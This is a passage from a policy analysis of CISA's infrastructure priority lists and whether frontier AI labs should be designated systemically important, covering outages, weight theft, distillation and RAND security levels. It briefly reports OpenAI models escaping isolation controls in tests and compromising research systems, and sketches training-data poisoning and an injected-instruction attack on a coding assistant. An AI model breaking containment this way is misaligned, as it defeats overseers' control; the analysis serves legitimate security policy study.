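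The part of the agency that deals with companies seems to have been cut most. Montgomery cited press reports that CISA had cut staff in its Stakeholder Engagement Division by as much as 95 percent. He also told the subcommittee that the president's budget proposal for fiscal year 2027 would cut another $707 million from the agency, including 65 percent of its money for stakeholder engagement. Congress decides the actual budget, but the proposal showed how little the White House planned to spend on the relationships that a priority list is supposed to guide.

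The administration has since begun to rebuild CISA. In June 2026 the Secretary of Homeland Security promised to hire about 600 people, but Nick Andersen, who had become acting director, cared less about that total than about filling "critical gaps" quickly, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In October CISA published a strategy called CISA 2030, with a yearlong schedule for reviewing what the agency can do, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*. CISA also promised guidance on companies' dependence on outside suppliers, a common reason one company's failure spreads to others.

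CISA, which keeps the priority lists, mentioned AI only briefly in its strategy, according to *CISA promises proactive critical infrastructure defense in new strategic plan* (Geller, 2026). The White House had meanwhile set up the administration's main AI security effort, a task force that promised to protect Americans from the technology's cybersecurity risks. *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing* (Geller, 2026) reports that CISA was absent from public discussions of the task force, and that experts warned the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without the agency.

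### The hundred companies

On November 17, 2026, Andersen said CISA had identified about 100 owners of critical infrastructure for talks on hardening their systems. Officials chose them in three steps, according to Starks.

1. An intergovernmental body, the Homeland Defense Working Group, identified companies that perform the functions most important to the economy, public health and safety, national security and defense infrastructure.
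2. CISA compared those companies with five to six years of intelligence about what foreign adversaries seemed to value most. The evidence included where hackers had already "pre-positioned" themselves and where adversaries were spending their research and development budgets.
3. CISA chose the companies that appeared in both groups for its first talks, and brought in the lead agencies for their sectors.

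Pre-positioning means gaining secret access to a system now in order to disrupt it later. In the campaign that American officials call Volt Typhoon, Chinese state hackers entered transportation networks, energy grids and water utilities and then stayed hidden. Intelligence officials believe the hackers intended to use this access in a future crisis to slow the military and cause panic.

Suppose officials are considering three companies. The first supplies electricity to a major naval base, and investigators have found Chinese hackers in its network. The second processes a large share of the country's medical payments, but no foreign government has shown any interest in it. The third makes an industrial sensor whose designs foreign spies have tried to steal for years, but other manufacturers could easily take its place. CISA would start with the electricity company, because it is the only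 one that is both vital and a target of foreign adversaries.

The usual formula for risk, which the Department of Homeland Security sometimes uses, multiplies threat, vulnerability and consequence. In a ranking based on this formula, a very high score on one factor can make up for a low score on another, so the payment processor might still come near the top. By contrast, the comparison Andersen described requires both importance and evidence of hostile interest, which produces a shorter list without having to score either.

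This is a sensible way for a depleted agency to decide whom to call first, because a vital company with foreign hackers already inside its network has a more urgent problem than one without them. CISA can also open the conversation with something specific instead of general advice about security.

This method would be a poor way to decide who belongs in a permanent tier. Intelligence agencies can count only the activity they detect, and the most skilled intruders may leave no trace. Five or six years of records will favor long-standing targets over companies that became vital recently. The method also gives little weight to criminals and accidents, which caused the Change Healthcare and CrowdStrike outages. Neither company would necessarily have passed the second step before its outage.

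Andersen called the 100 companies an "initial workstream," and said CISA would also need to speak with the suppliers they depend on. He wanted the talks to include providers of information technology, industrial control technology and cybersecurity. If each company had only five important suppliers, with no overlap, the effort would grow to 600 companies, more than the list under NSM-22. In practice many companies would share suppliers, and identifying those suppliers would be among the most useful results.

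The talks have included assessments under the CI Fortify program, in which companies work out how they would isolate their systems during an attack and recover afterward. For example, a pipeline operator might ask whether it could keep pumping fuel by hand after disconnecting its business network. Andersen said the conversations had been productive, but they had only just begun, and he did not report any changes companies had made.

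Starks does not mention the NSM-22 list, so it is unclear whether the working group started from it. The effort shows that the executive branch is still interested in a small group of vital companies after a change of administration, deep staff cuts and doubts about NSM-22. But CISA cannot compel the companies to act, as IT Brew's *CISA to prioritize new hires in 2026* (2025) noted.

### What a list can deliver

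Officials can carry out more of the Solarium Commission's bargain without Congress than the record since 2013 might suggest. The table shows which parts they can do under existing powers and which would need a new law.

| Part of the bargain | Possible without a new law | Needs a new law |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Choose companies and revise the list | A test and a cap that a new president cannot change |
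| Threat warnings | Brief listed companies first | Deadlines that outlast the administration |
| Help after an attack | Give listed companies priority | A lasting commitment to provide help |
| Private meetings | Run a forum such as ANCHOR-CI | A forum that the department cannot abolish |
| Security standards | Recommend them, or require them where agencies already have the power | Binding standards for companies with no security regulator |
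| Supply chain reports | Ask for them | A general power to demand them |
| Penalties | Enforce existing rules | Fines for companies that no existing rules cover |
| Protection from lawsuits | None | All of it |

Support is the easier half to provide without a law because it mostly depends on how officials spend their time. A president can tell intelligence agencies to brief 100 companies each month and tell CISA to answer their calls first. But another official can reverse the decision. The monthly classified briefings for infrastructure owners ended in 2025 when the intelligence center that gave them closed.

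Imposing duties without a law is harder than making a list, though the government has some leverage. Financial regulators already supervise banks' security, and federal agencies can write security requirements into contracts and grants. In 2013 Obama asked officials to study the use of contract requirements, and NSM-22 encouraged agencies to use purchasing and grant rules to promote minimum standards. A company on the list that sells heavily to the government might accept strict terms to keep its contracts, but one with no federal business and no security regulator could decline them.

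Officials do not need a law to ask companies about their suppliers, and federal law already protects some voluntarily submitted information from public disclosure. But the map of dependencies becomes much less useful if important companies are missing. If 70 of the 100 companies answered, CISA might find many shared suppliers but could not be sure it had found the most dangerous one. The companies with the weakest arrangements would also have the most reason not to answer.

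A priority list made without a law cannot create penalties or protect companies from lawsuits. CISA cannot invent a fine for ignoring its advice, and many lawsuits over breaches rest on state law, which a president cannot suspend for a company by putting it on a list. Penalties and legal protection also do the most to hold both sides to the bargain, because a company has more reason to meet a demanding standard if it risks a fine for falling short and gains legal protection for complying.

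A new law would not solve the capacity problem. The incident reporting law of March 2022 gave CISA until October 2025 to finish its rule. The agency missed that deadline and a later target of May 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times. As of September 2026, four and a half years after the law passed, companies still did not have to report incidents.

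## Whether frontier AI labs meet the test

The case for treating a frontier AI lab as systemically important has three premises:

1. Vital functions depend on the models of a few labs.
2. Customers could not easily replace those models.
3. If a model failed, the harm would spread to many other organizations.

On the evidence so far, an outage at a lab would be costly but probably not debilitating. The case for designation is stronger for a corrupted model, which could do damage in thousands of organizations before anyone noticed. Theft of a model's weights, the learned numbers that anyone with a copy can use to run the model, could also do great harm, but most definitions officials and legislators have written do not cover it.

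### How far vital functions depend on the labs

According to the American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026), about 60 percent of US infrastructure operators have already adopted AI. Government bodies have more than 440 "high-impact" uses for AI, in which its output is the main basis for a decision that significantly affects citizens or national security.

These figures do not show how much would go wrong if the models stopped working. A water utility counts as an adopter whether it uses a chatbot to draft letters or AI to run its pumps. A function depends on a model only if losing the model would do serious harm before people could find another way to do the work. The model's developer also matters, because much of the AI in infrastructure does not come from frontier labs.

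*The Invisible Backbone*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), collects evidence on individual sectors. ARI is an advocacy group that wants AI to become a critical infrastructure sector, so it had a strong incentive to look for dependence on AI. Most of its evidence shows that sectors use AI, but not that they depend on it.

Citing a 2024 Treasury report, ARI writes that banks have relied on AI to detect fraud for over a decade. Systems that old predate the labs' language models, so a lab's outage would not necessarily affect them. Banks are more likely to use a lab's model for newer tasks, such as writing code and answering customers, but most of that work can wait a few hours.

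Energy companies have also long used machine learning, mainly to analyze data from sensors, meters and power plants. Generative AI is now spreading to grid planning, permits and operations. A day's delay is tolerable for a permit application but not for grid control. Pendleton and colleagues note that a failed model at a bank might cause a needless fraud alert, while a failed AI control system at a utility might cut off power or water. That risk is a good reason to watch utilities closely, although such a control system may not use a frontier lab's model. Department of Energy researchers have warned that these models can give unpredictable outputs, which should make operators slow to give them control.

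The labs' models have spread furthest in software. In a 2025 survey, 51 percent of professional developers used AI tools every day. Microsoft's chief executive said that year that AI wrote up to 30 percent of the company's code. Microsoft sells such tools and so has an interest in high estimates, but current figures are surely higher. Even so, if coding assistants stopped working, existing programs would keep running and developers would write new ones more slowly. Security teams could suffer more, because models now find software flaws faster than companies normally fix them. A team that used a model to keep up would be exposed if it lost the model while attackers still had theirs.

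Defense provides the best evidence of dependence. In 2026 the Pentagon made Palantir's Maven Smart System a program of record, a step toward using it throughout military command. American forces used AI for real-time targeting in Iran, and the Washington Post, which ARI cites, described Anthropic's Claude as central to the campaign. Losing a model during such an operation could do harm within hours. But the Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017, before frontier language models existed, so some version of the system could presumably work without one. Outsiders cannot tell how long commanders would need to replace the model or how much slower they would be in the meantime.

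The first premise is therefore plausible for defense, partly true for software and weak for the rest. The weak cases may become stronger, since Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to displace human labor gradually, leaving fewer people who could step in. A utility that still employs its experienced operators can work around the loss of a model, but one that has let them go may have no other way to do the work.

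### Whether customers could switch

Several labs sell similar models, so customers should be able to replace any one of them, though switching might take anywhere from seconds to days depending on how well they have prepared. Ticong (2026) explains in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* that software tied to one lab can switch automatically only if engineers have already set up a fallback. Otherwise they may have to rebuild prompts, arrange access and reconnect other systems while the service is down.

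Switching also requires another lab's service to be working. On September 3, 2026, Anthropic and SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, began reporting problems within minutes of each other shortly after 9:25 a.m. Eastern time. OpenAI followed at 10:43. Outages are common, but Walker (2026) noted that morning in *Widespread AI outage underway* that it was unusual for all three labs to have one at once. Some users of Google's Gemini also complained, though Google had not confirmed a widespread failure.

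Ticong calculated that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had problems at the same time for 93 minutes. That may overstate the overlap, because it matches the time from the start of OpenAI's errors to the end of Anthropic's. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that OpenAI fixed its first fault, a routing error, after about half an hour and later recorded a second period of errors, so ChatGPT may have worked normally in between. Cornelißen's *Drei Stunden ohne ChatGPT, Claude und Grok* (2026) lists seven affected versions of Claude, including older ones, so moving to another Claude model would not have helped Anthropic's customers much.

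SpaceXAI blamed an outage at its computing center in Memphis and apologized to its "impacted compute partners," presumably companies that rent capacity there. Nobody has confirmed that the three labs' failures had a common cause. But labs share suppliers, and a failure at a supplier can stop a lab's service. In December 2024, one of OpenAI's cloud providers lost power at a data center. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT and several other services returned errors more than 90 percent of the time, and ChatGPT took 7 hours and 40 minutes to recover fully. OpenAI had copies of its databases in other regions, but the cloud provider had to switch to them manually.

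Another OpenAI failure began when a cloud provider took one of the company's database copies offline for scheduled maintenance. OpenAI found that its own software then made the problem worse by repeatedly retrying failed requests. ilert's *Postmortem Library*, which appears to describe the same failure, traces it to an identity service used by both ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex.

Customers often cannot tell which suppliers the labs share. During a disruption in July 2026, OpenAI said it was working on a fix with a "downstream infrastructure provider" but did not name the company, BTW Media reported. A hospital that buys from two labs as a precaution may not know whether both rely on the same data center.

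Open-weight models offer a way around this problem. Because their developers publish the weights, a customer can run a model on its own computers and keep using it during a lab's outage. But the customer needs suitable chips and staff, and must set the system up in advance. Open-weight models may also give weaker results on difficult tasks, so they are a good backup for summarizing documents but not for work that only the best models can do. The abilities needed for that work appeared only recently, however, so few organizations can have depended on them for long, and many should still remember how to manage without them.

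### What the outages show about dependence

AI services fail often. Ookla, the company behind the outage tracker Downdetector, defines a "high-signal disruption day" as one when users file more than ten times a service's median daily number of reports. According to IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla*, four major AI apps together had six such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51.

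The increase partly reflects popularity, since more users file more complaints. ICTbusiness's *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* notes that Claude had almost no reports in early 2025, before its use grew. ChatGPT had only two disruption days in early 2026, and its typical daily number of reports fell by almost half in the year to April.

Later incidents varied in severity. On November 25, 2026, some ChatGPT users saw errors over a period of 4 hours and 24 minutes, according to IsAIDownNow's *ChatGPT problems on 25 November 2026* (2026). Anthropic took about six days in October to resolve a problem with Claude, but NoCrash's *Claude / Anthropic outage* (2026) reports little detail in the official record, so the incident should not be counted as six days without Claude.

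This history gives doubters their best argument. If vital work could not survive a few hours without Claude, so many interruptions should have caused visible damage. OECD's *Major Outage Disrupts Anthropic's Claude AI Services* (2026), an AI incident database entry, describes a major outage on June 23 that affected users around the world, but reports no direct physical harm. Few sensible managers would rely on a service with Claude's record for work that cannot be interrupted, and operators seem to have either kept the models away from such work or kept another way of doing it.

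Outages of older technology show how much disruption the country can absorb. Microsoft's Outlook email service was down for roughly a day in November 2026 (Neely, *Outages are now a strategy problem*, 2026). Email is at least as deeply embedded in office work as chatbots are, yet *Microsoft's Outlook Outage Exposes Tech Dependencies CFOs Aren't Pricing In* (PYMNTS, 2026) treated the failure mainly as a financial risk that companies had underestimated.

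The doubters' argument has two limits. Short outages are weak evidence about long ones, because a customer that can wait a day will barely notice a four-hour outage but may suffer badly in a four-day one. Outages of public services also may not affect the models that military and intelligence agencies use on classified networks, where dependence is probably greatest.

### Whether the harm would spread

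Harm could spread because many products run on the same few models. ARI cites a warning from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that such an "algorithmic monoculture" makes failures in different organizations more likely to happen together. For example, a bank and a hospital with no dealings with each other could make the same mistake at the same time because they use the same model.

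A model that gives subtly bad answers is harder to detect than one that stops answering, because a model's outputs normally vary with the context. Attackers could cause this by slipping harmful examples into the model's training data. Labs also train on much of the same data, so poisoned examples on a popular website could affect several models at once, in which case switching to another lab's model would not help.

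Customers cannot rely on their staff to catch the errors. ARI cites a review of 74 studies in health care, aviation and the military, which found that people scrutinize a decision less once an automated system has suggested an answer.

ARI's nearest example of a corrupted product is an attack in July 2025 on Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant with 964,000 installations. An attacker inserted malicious instructions, and a widely used software marketplace distributed the altered version. Only a syntax error stopped the instructions from running. The attack shows how quickly one supplier's lapse can reach many users, but it changed the software around a model, not the model itself. So the third premise is credible, but it depends more on reasoning about how models spread than on a past disaster.

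### A week-long outage

Suppose a lab that handles 40 percent of the country's business use of AI goes offline for seven days. Customers with a backup provider can switch within minutes, but only if the other labs have enough computing power to serve them. The American Security Project says that demand for AI computing already exceeds supply. If the other labs serve the remaining 60 percent and can increase their output by a tenth, they can absorb 6 of the missing 40 percentage points, leaving 34 unmet even though each customer on its own could have switched.

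By the third day, software projects are late and customer service lines are jammed. Other labs ration access, so their customers are affected too. But claims and payments that do not pass through a model continue, unlike in the 2024 attack on Change Healthcare, when hospitals ran short of cash. Officials could reasonably call this "nationally significant and cascading" harm, the standard in NSM-22. It would probably not be the catastrophe that the Solarium Commission's July 2020 staff draft required. Whether it would be debilitating, as the 2001 definition requires, depends on how many operators of essential services had given up their manual alternatives.

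A week is also much longer than any complete AI outage on record. A lab can copy its model to other data centers, so keeping it offline for a week would take an unusually destructive attack, the loss of several sites, or a decision to shut down.

### A tampered model

Suppose an intruder poisons a lab's training data so that its coding model sometimes writes a hidden weakness into login software. The lab discovers this after six weeks. It can withdraw the model in an hour, but the model's code is already running at hospitals, banks and software companies, and the software companies have passed it on to their customers. Each organization must find and replace the bad code, and some do not know which of their programs contain it. Until they replace it, the intruder can choose which of them to attack.

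Of the four cases, this one best fits the idea of systemic importance. It resembles the SolarWinds hack of 2020, in which malicious code arrived through a trusted supplier. Switching to another model does not repair code already in use. NSM-22 covers the case because the model would malfunction. The definition of national critical functions also covers it, since "corruption" or "dysfunction" counts as well as disruption. The 2001 phrase "incapacity or destruction" fits awkwardly, because no system stops working until an attacker uses the weakness. It would still cover the case if officials considered the systems an attacker could disable through the weakness.

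Skeptics can fairly reply that ordinary testing and code review might catch the weakness early, and that poisoning a model precisely enough to be useful is difficult. Both factors make the event less likely, but under a test based on consequences, they would keep a lab out of the tier only if they also limited the damage.

### Stolen weights

In the third case, foreign spies copy a lab's best model over a weekend. The lab still has its own copy, so its service continues and customers notice nothing. The lab cannot delete the spies' copy or control how people use it, so the theft cannot be undone. The spies could remove the model's safeguards and use it to search for weaknesses in American utilities. ARI reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview identified thousands of high- and critical-severity software vulnerabilities, which gives some idea of what a thief could gain.

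The various definitions treat this theft very differently.

| Wording | Would it cover stolen weights? |
|---|---|
| 2001 definition: "incapacity or destruction" | No; the lab still has a working model |
| National critical functions: "disruption, corruption, or dysfunction" | Perhaps, through a function that concerns sensitive information |
| Solarium report, March 2020: disruption | No |
| Staff draft, July 2020: damage or unauthorized access | Yes, if the theft could lead to one of the listed harms and the exclusion for commercial technology did not apply |
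| Later commission draft: "impairment" | Probably not |
| Katko's bill, 2021: disruption or compromise | Yes, if the effect would be debilitating and the model was already critical infrastructure |
| Langevin's amendment, 2022: disruption | Only if the Secretary of Homeland Security treated theft as another appropriate factor |
| NSM-22, 2024: "disruption or malfunction" | No |

The 2001 definition is about systems and assets that the country cannot do without, and the country still has the model after the theft. That weakens any argument that the theft destroys an asset, namely the country's exclusive control of the model. If the spies later used the model to shut down a water system, the definition would cover the water system, not the lab.

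A better argument that frontier labs meet the test rests on the definition of national critical functions. CISA's list includes "Protect Sensitive Information," and losing the weights of a leading model would be a serious failure of that function at one company. Officials would still have to show that the failure was debilitating for the country. A theft that cost a lab billions of dollars but gave the thief little new capability would not qualify.

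The July 2020 draft comes closest because it mentions unauthorized access that could lead to one of its listed harms. A stolen model that could help disable power or water systems might qualify, but one that could help someone make a biological weapon might not, because those deaths would not result from an interrupted service. The draft also excludes commercial information technology, which would probably rule out a model sold to the public.

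Representative Katko's bill was simpler, because "compromise" naturally includes theft. But the bill applied only to elements of critical infrastructure, so a model would first have to meet the 2001 definition because of a harm other than theft, such as an outage.

The Cyberspace Solarium Commission's later draft uses "impairment" in the test for choosing companies and "compromise" in the purpose of the council that would write security standards. Theft would therefore probably not bring a lab into the tier, but the council could write standards to prevent theft at labs already in the tier for another reason. This may be the most practical way to address the theft of model weights under the existing proposals. It would leave out any lab whose weights would be dangerous if stolen but which was not yet important to customers.

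Rivals can also copy much of a model's ability without stealing a file. In distillation, they send a model huge numbers of questions and train their own model on the answers. In April 2026 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy described "industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models. Since the questions look much like ordinary use, even a test based on unauthorized access might not cover distillation.

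### A model used only in-house

In the last case, a lab keeps its strongest model for its own researchers and sells only weaker ones. Nobody outside the lab would notice if the strongest model stopped working, so the first two premises fail. However capable the model was, the effects of an outage would not qualify it under NSM-22 or the 2001 definition.

The model could still be the most damaging thing to steal. The July 2020 draft would suit this case better than the previous one, because a model that the lab does not sell is hard to describe as a commercial product. An attacker could also reach the public indirectly by tampering with the model. If the lab's researchers used it to write code and prepare training data for the models the lab sells, the tampering could corrupt those models too. The harm would then spread much as in the tampering case, but the extra step would make the source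 harder to find.

It would therefore matter whether officials designated a particular system or the whole company. If they designated only the lab's public service, the security duties might not apply to the stronger model. If they designated the company because of that service, officials could protect both the service and the model. A lab with no customers would fall outside almost all of the tests.

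### Cloud providers and data centers

If the main worry is an outage, a cloud provider may be a better candidate than a lab. The providers that host AI models also host databases, payment systems and email, so it is much easier to show that vital functions depend on them. OpenAI's December 2024 outage began with a supplier's power failure, so more careful model training would not have prevented it.

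Data centers are also exposed to physical attack. The American Security Project reports that Iranian drones struck three Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain on March 1, 2026, the first publicly confirmed military attack on data centers that can run AI. The think tank also warns that attackers could manipulate a large data center's computing work to make its power demand jump or fall by more than 100 megawatts, which could set off failures across the grid. Data centers have already disconnected unexpectedly from the eastern and Texas grids.

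A single data center is less clearly systemically important. If a lab runs its model at five sites, losing one may do little harm when the others have spare capacity, but could be serious when they are already full or all need a database held at the lost site. Officials would have to look at a provider's whole network and spare capacity to know which case applies.

However, designating only cloud providers would leave a large gap. Good data center security can stop a thief from copying weights from the center's machines, but it cannot stop a lab employee who has permission to copy them, or prevent a lab from training on poisoned data. Cloud providers are therefore the better candidates for designation when the aim is to prevent outages, and labs when the aim is to prevent tampering and theft.

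Some AI developers also provide computing power to others. Google, which develops Gemini, runs one of the largest cloud businesses, and SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, supplies computing power to partners. The commission's later draft defines a cloud provider broadly, as any nongovernmental organization that makes computing resources available on demand. It would also let officials designate facilities, systems and assets "either alone or in combination," which seems to cover a model together with the data centers that run it, even if different companies own them.

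## What the bargain would do for a frontier AI lab

Under the Cyberspace Solarium Commission's later draft law, a frontier AI lab in the tier would have to meet security standards in return for faster warnings about foreign spies and broad protection from lawsuits. The warnings would suit labs better than the standards, which are meant for every kind of infrastructure and would probably be too general to stop those spies from stealing a model. The protection from lawsuits could leave the public worse off unless Congress tied it to rules about model weights.

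### What it takes to protect model weights

The usual yardstick for protecting weights comes from RAND, a nonprofit research organization that interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them from frontier AI companies (RAND, 2024). RAND defined five security levels by the attackers a lab could probably stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers a lab could probably stop | Examples of what the lab must do | Could one rule for all sectors require this? |
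|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Take basic precautions | Yes |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | Keep weights only on servers; require hardware security keys for sensitive access; have outsiders review its security | Mostly |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, corporate spies and disgruntled employees | Let staff use weights only through software that makes copying hard; run an insider threat program | Partly |
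| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Use hardware to limit how fast data can leave; vet investors | Rarely |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Keep weights on a completely isolated network except when serving customers; supervise everyone with physical access | No |

Under the commission's draft, the council that writes the standards would have to use existing industry best practices as far as possible. RAND describes SL2 similarly, as security fundamentals and the latest best practices applied throughout an organization, so the council's standards would probably put a lab near SL2. That would stop many ordinary hackers, but SL2 does not address foreign intelligence services or dishonest employees, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks for a lab at that level.

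The council could set somewhat stricter requirements without mentioning AI. A rule that companies must restrict and monitor bulk copying of their most sensitive data would suit a bank's customer records as well as a lab's model weights, and it would take a lab part of the way to SL3.

The measures at SL4 and SL5 are much more specialized. Frontier models take up terabytes, so limiting how fast data can leave the lab gives its security staff time to notice a theft. At one megabyte per second, a thief would need about 23 days to copy a two-terabyte model. A hospital or stock exchange could hardly operate under such a limit.

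Some of RAND's experts thought these limits extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. Rules whose value is this uncertain need frequent revision, but the draft's process is slow because the council must vote on standards before the Secretary of Homeland Security turns them into regulations. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in May 2026, instead calls for data center standards that are specific to AI, easy to update and designed to protect productivity.

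RAND judged in 2024 that no lab could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from the national security agencies. A law that simply ordered labs to resist the best foreign spies would have demanded something they could not do alone. The commission's idea of pairing duties with government support therefore makes particular sense for the labs. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) similarly argues that Washington must treat the labs' security as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision.

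### How secure the labs are now

Outsiders cannot easily tell which level a lab meets. In *Security*, a talk about data centers and model weights published by the research organization FAR.AI, the speaker warned before giving an estimate that the information was "not publicly stated anywhere." The speaker also said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own hardware and laptops, but that labs would probably reduce this practice. A lab that allowed this practice would fall short of SL2.

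Labs have said more about their security aims than about their results. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it adopted a stricter security standard aimed mainly at sophisticated non-government attackers, which is roughly the aim of SL3. Google DeepMind's safety framework that year used RAND's levels to recommend stronger security for models with more dangerous abilities. These statements do not show whether either company's defenses would survive a serious attack.

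Labs' internal controls have sometimes failed. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (October 2026) describes cybersecurity tests in which the company's own models got around the controls meant to isolate them. The models compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure, as well as systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Unlike most thieves, the models started inside OpenAI's network, but an intruder who got that far might have exploited the same weaknesses.

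OpenAI now wants governments to require AI developers, and the companies that host or deploy models, to secure the systems they control. The trade associations that fought Representative Langevin's amendment in 2022 did not offer to accept such a duty. A lab that favors requirements in general may still oppose a particular standard, but Congress would start from an easier position than it did with the banks.

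### Rules written for AI

The Secretary could add sector-specific requirements to the standards, but only if the sector's lead agency and security regulator agreed. AI is not one of the 16 existing sectors, so a lab that officials placed outside them would have neither agency. ARI also complains that AI lacks protection standards that match its growing role in critical operations, and this clause would do little to supply them.

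Officials could treat the lab as part of the information technology sector. CISA leads that sector and belongs to the Secretary's own department, so its consent should be easy to get. But the sector has no security regulator to ask for consent. A court might decide that CISA's consent is enough, or that the Secretary cannot add requirements to a sector without a regulator. A lab that disliked a costly rule about weights would have good reason to take this question to court.

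AI would also have no vote of its own on the council, because each vote belongs to one of the 16 existing sectors and AI isn't one of them. The council could still learn what labs need, because the draft requires it to collect information from sources including the owners of designated infrastructure, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive systems. But the council could use what it learned only in standards that also apply to pipelines and banks, or in nonbinding recommendations.

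Congress could fix this with a small change that lets the Secretary add requirements for a technology as well as for a sector. A rule could then cover any designated company that stores the weights of a frontier model, including a cloud provider that holds them for a lab. Congress would still have to choose an agency to advise on the rule, which is part of the larger question of who should lead the government's work with AI companies.

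### Who could judge a lab's security

The yearly certificate of compliance suits a power plant better than a lab. A lab may train several models in a year and move their weights to new data centers, so a certificate that was accurate in January might be out of date by summer.

The Secretary could also order an assessment of a lab, but in 2026 no single agency has everything it needs to do this well.

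CISA has long assessed companies' defenses, but it has lost many of its staff and has little visible role in the administration's AI work. NSA knows far more about the foreign intelligence services that labs must resist. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) told NSA, through its AI Security Center, and other national security officials to form partnerships with AI companies. These can include joint exercises in which testers attack a lab's systems, help with data center security, and technical support like that given to defense contractors. But the partnerships are for "willing" companies, so NSA cannot use them to inspect a lab that refuses.

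The draft offers a good solution by letting the Secretary use any agency's resources for an assessment if its head agrees. CISA could then lead an inspection with testers from NSA. NSPM-11 also gave officials 120 days to prepare standard methods for checking high-security AI systems. These methods are for the government's own national security systems, but inspectors could adapt them for labs.

A similar-sounding government program tests what a model can do, not how easily someone could steal it. An executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, set up classified benchmarks that NSA administers and a period of government review before a model's release, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). Labs can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before its wider release (Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system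 for early government access* (2026)). NSA might therefore know a lot about a model's hacking ability without having examined the servers that hold its weights.

The review program is also officially voluntary. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* notes that the order rules out mandatory licensing. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, nonetheless called the result a "de facto" licensing system, and pointed out in October that the administration had not published the framework behind it. Without it, outsiders could not be sure which models the program covered.

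*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes closer supervision than the draft provides. It would place independent examiners inside AI companies, as the government does at large banks and nuclear plants. Permanent examiners would notice when a lab moved its weights or gave more people access to them, which an occasional inspection could miss.

Any inspection would create a risk, because a detailed account of how a lab guards its weights would be very useful to a thief. The draft protects such information from public disclosure, but that would not stop a foreign spy from stealing it. The department's inspector general would have up to four years to complete the first audit of how well officials safeguarded the information. A lab would be safer if inspectors left its most sensitive records on the premises.

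The supply chain reports would mainly help CISA. The lab would benefit only if CISA told it about a dangerous dependency that it could not see for itself.

### What warnings labs already receive

The government already shares intelligence with labs at its own discretion. In April 2026 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued NSTM-4, a memorandum on foreign campaigns to copy American models through distillation. According to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*, the office said the government would share information with labs about the tactics and actors involved, help companies coordinate their defenses, develop best practices with industry, and explore ways to hold the foreign companies accountable.

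In September, NSA, the FBI and CISA warned that six China-based AI companies had used large-scale distillation against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models (eSecurity Planet, *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, 2026). NSPM-11 allows broader help, including intelligence about threats other than distillation. In December, NSA confirmed that it was working with labs against foreign intelligence services targeting their "models, research, and people" (Lotz, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*, 2026).

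The draft's main advantage is that it would require warnings, which would be due within five days, or within 24 hours for imminent threats. The duty would cover any credible threat to the lab, whereas NSTM-4 promises information about distillation. The broader coverage is important because labs have other serious weaknesses. Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee in April that they were also vulnerable to network intrusions and insiders, and that efforts against distillation should favor measures that help with other threats too.

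For example, an intelligence agency might learn on a Monday that a foreign service had recruited an engineer at a designated lab. Under the draft, the Director of National Intelligence would have until Saturday to warn the lab. NSTM-4's promises would not apply, because nobody was distilling a model. NSPM-11 would allow a warning but not guarantee one. However, the Director could use the draft's national security exception to stay silent if a warning might expose the source. Officials would be most tempted to do this in cases involving spies.

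The five-day duty would help less against distillation. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already disclosed large-scale attempts to extract their models' abilities before the White House acted. A lab can see suspicious questions from thousands of accounts, while the government may be better able to establish who controls those accounts. Both need to share what they know, but the deadline would apply only to the government.

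Labs also need to share information with each other, but antitrust law makes them cautious because they are competitors. Just Security cites an April report that their sharing through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, was still limited for this reason. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission responded to a similar worry in 2014 by stating that antitrust law should not obstruct legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information. Congress built on that statement in a 2015 law, which was due to expire on September 30, 2026, unless renewed.

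The draft contains no antitrust protection, but it requires anonymous warnings after an attack on a designated company, which would partly make up for this. If two labs were designated, the government could pass a warning from one to the other without the labs contacting each other directly. With so few labs, the recipient might guess which lab was attacked, but it would still learn about the method of attack.

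As part of the existing voluntary help, NSPM-11 allows agencies to help labs vet their personnel, which the draft does not mention. If spies are recruiting employees, vetting may prevent more thefts than a warning that arrives after an employee has begun copying files.

However, outsiders cannot easily judge this voluntary help. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that lawmakers called the administration's AI strategy "ad-hoc" while the administration worked with companies on secret safety measures. Under the draft, Congress would at least receive yearly reports on how well the intelligence agencies were sharing information.

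The draft would also give a lab priority for government help after an attack. That help could be valuable if intruders had tampered with a model or shut down its service. After a theft, officials could help the lab find out how the thieves got in and close the gap, but they could not take back the stolen copies.

### A lawsuit over stolen weights

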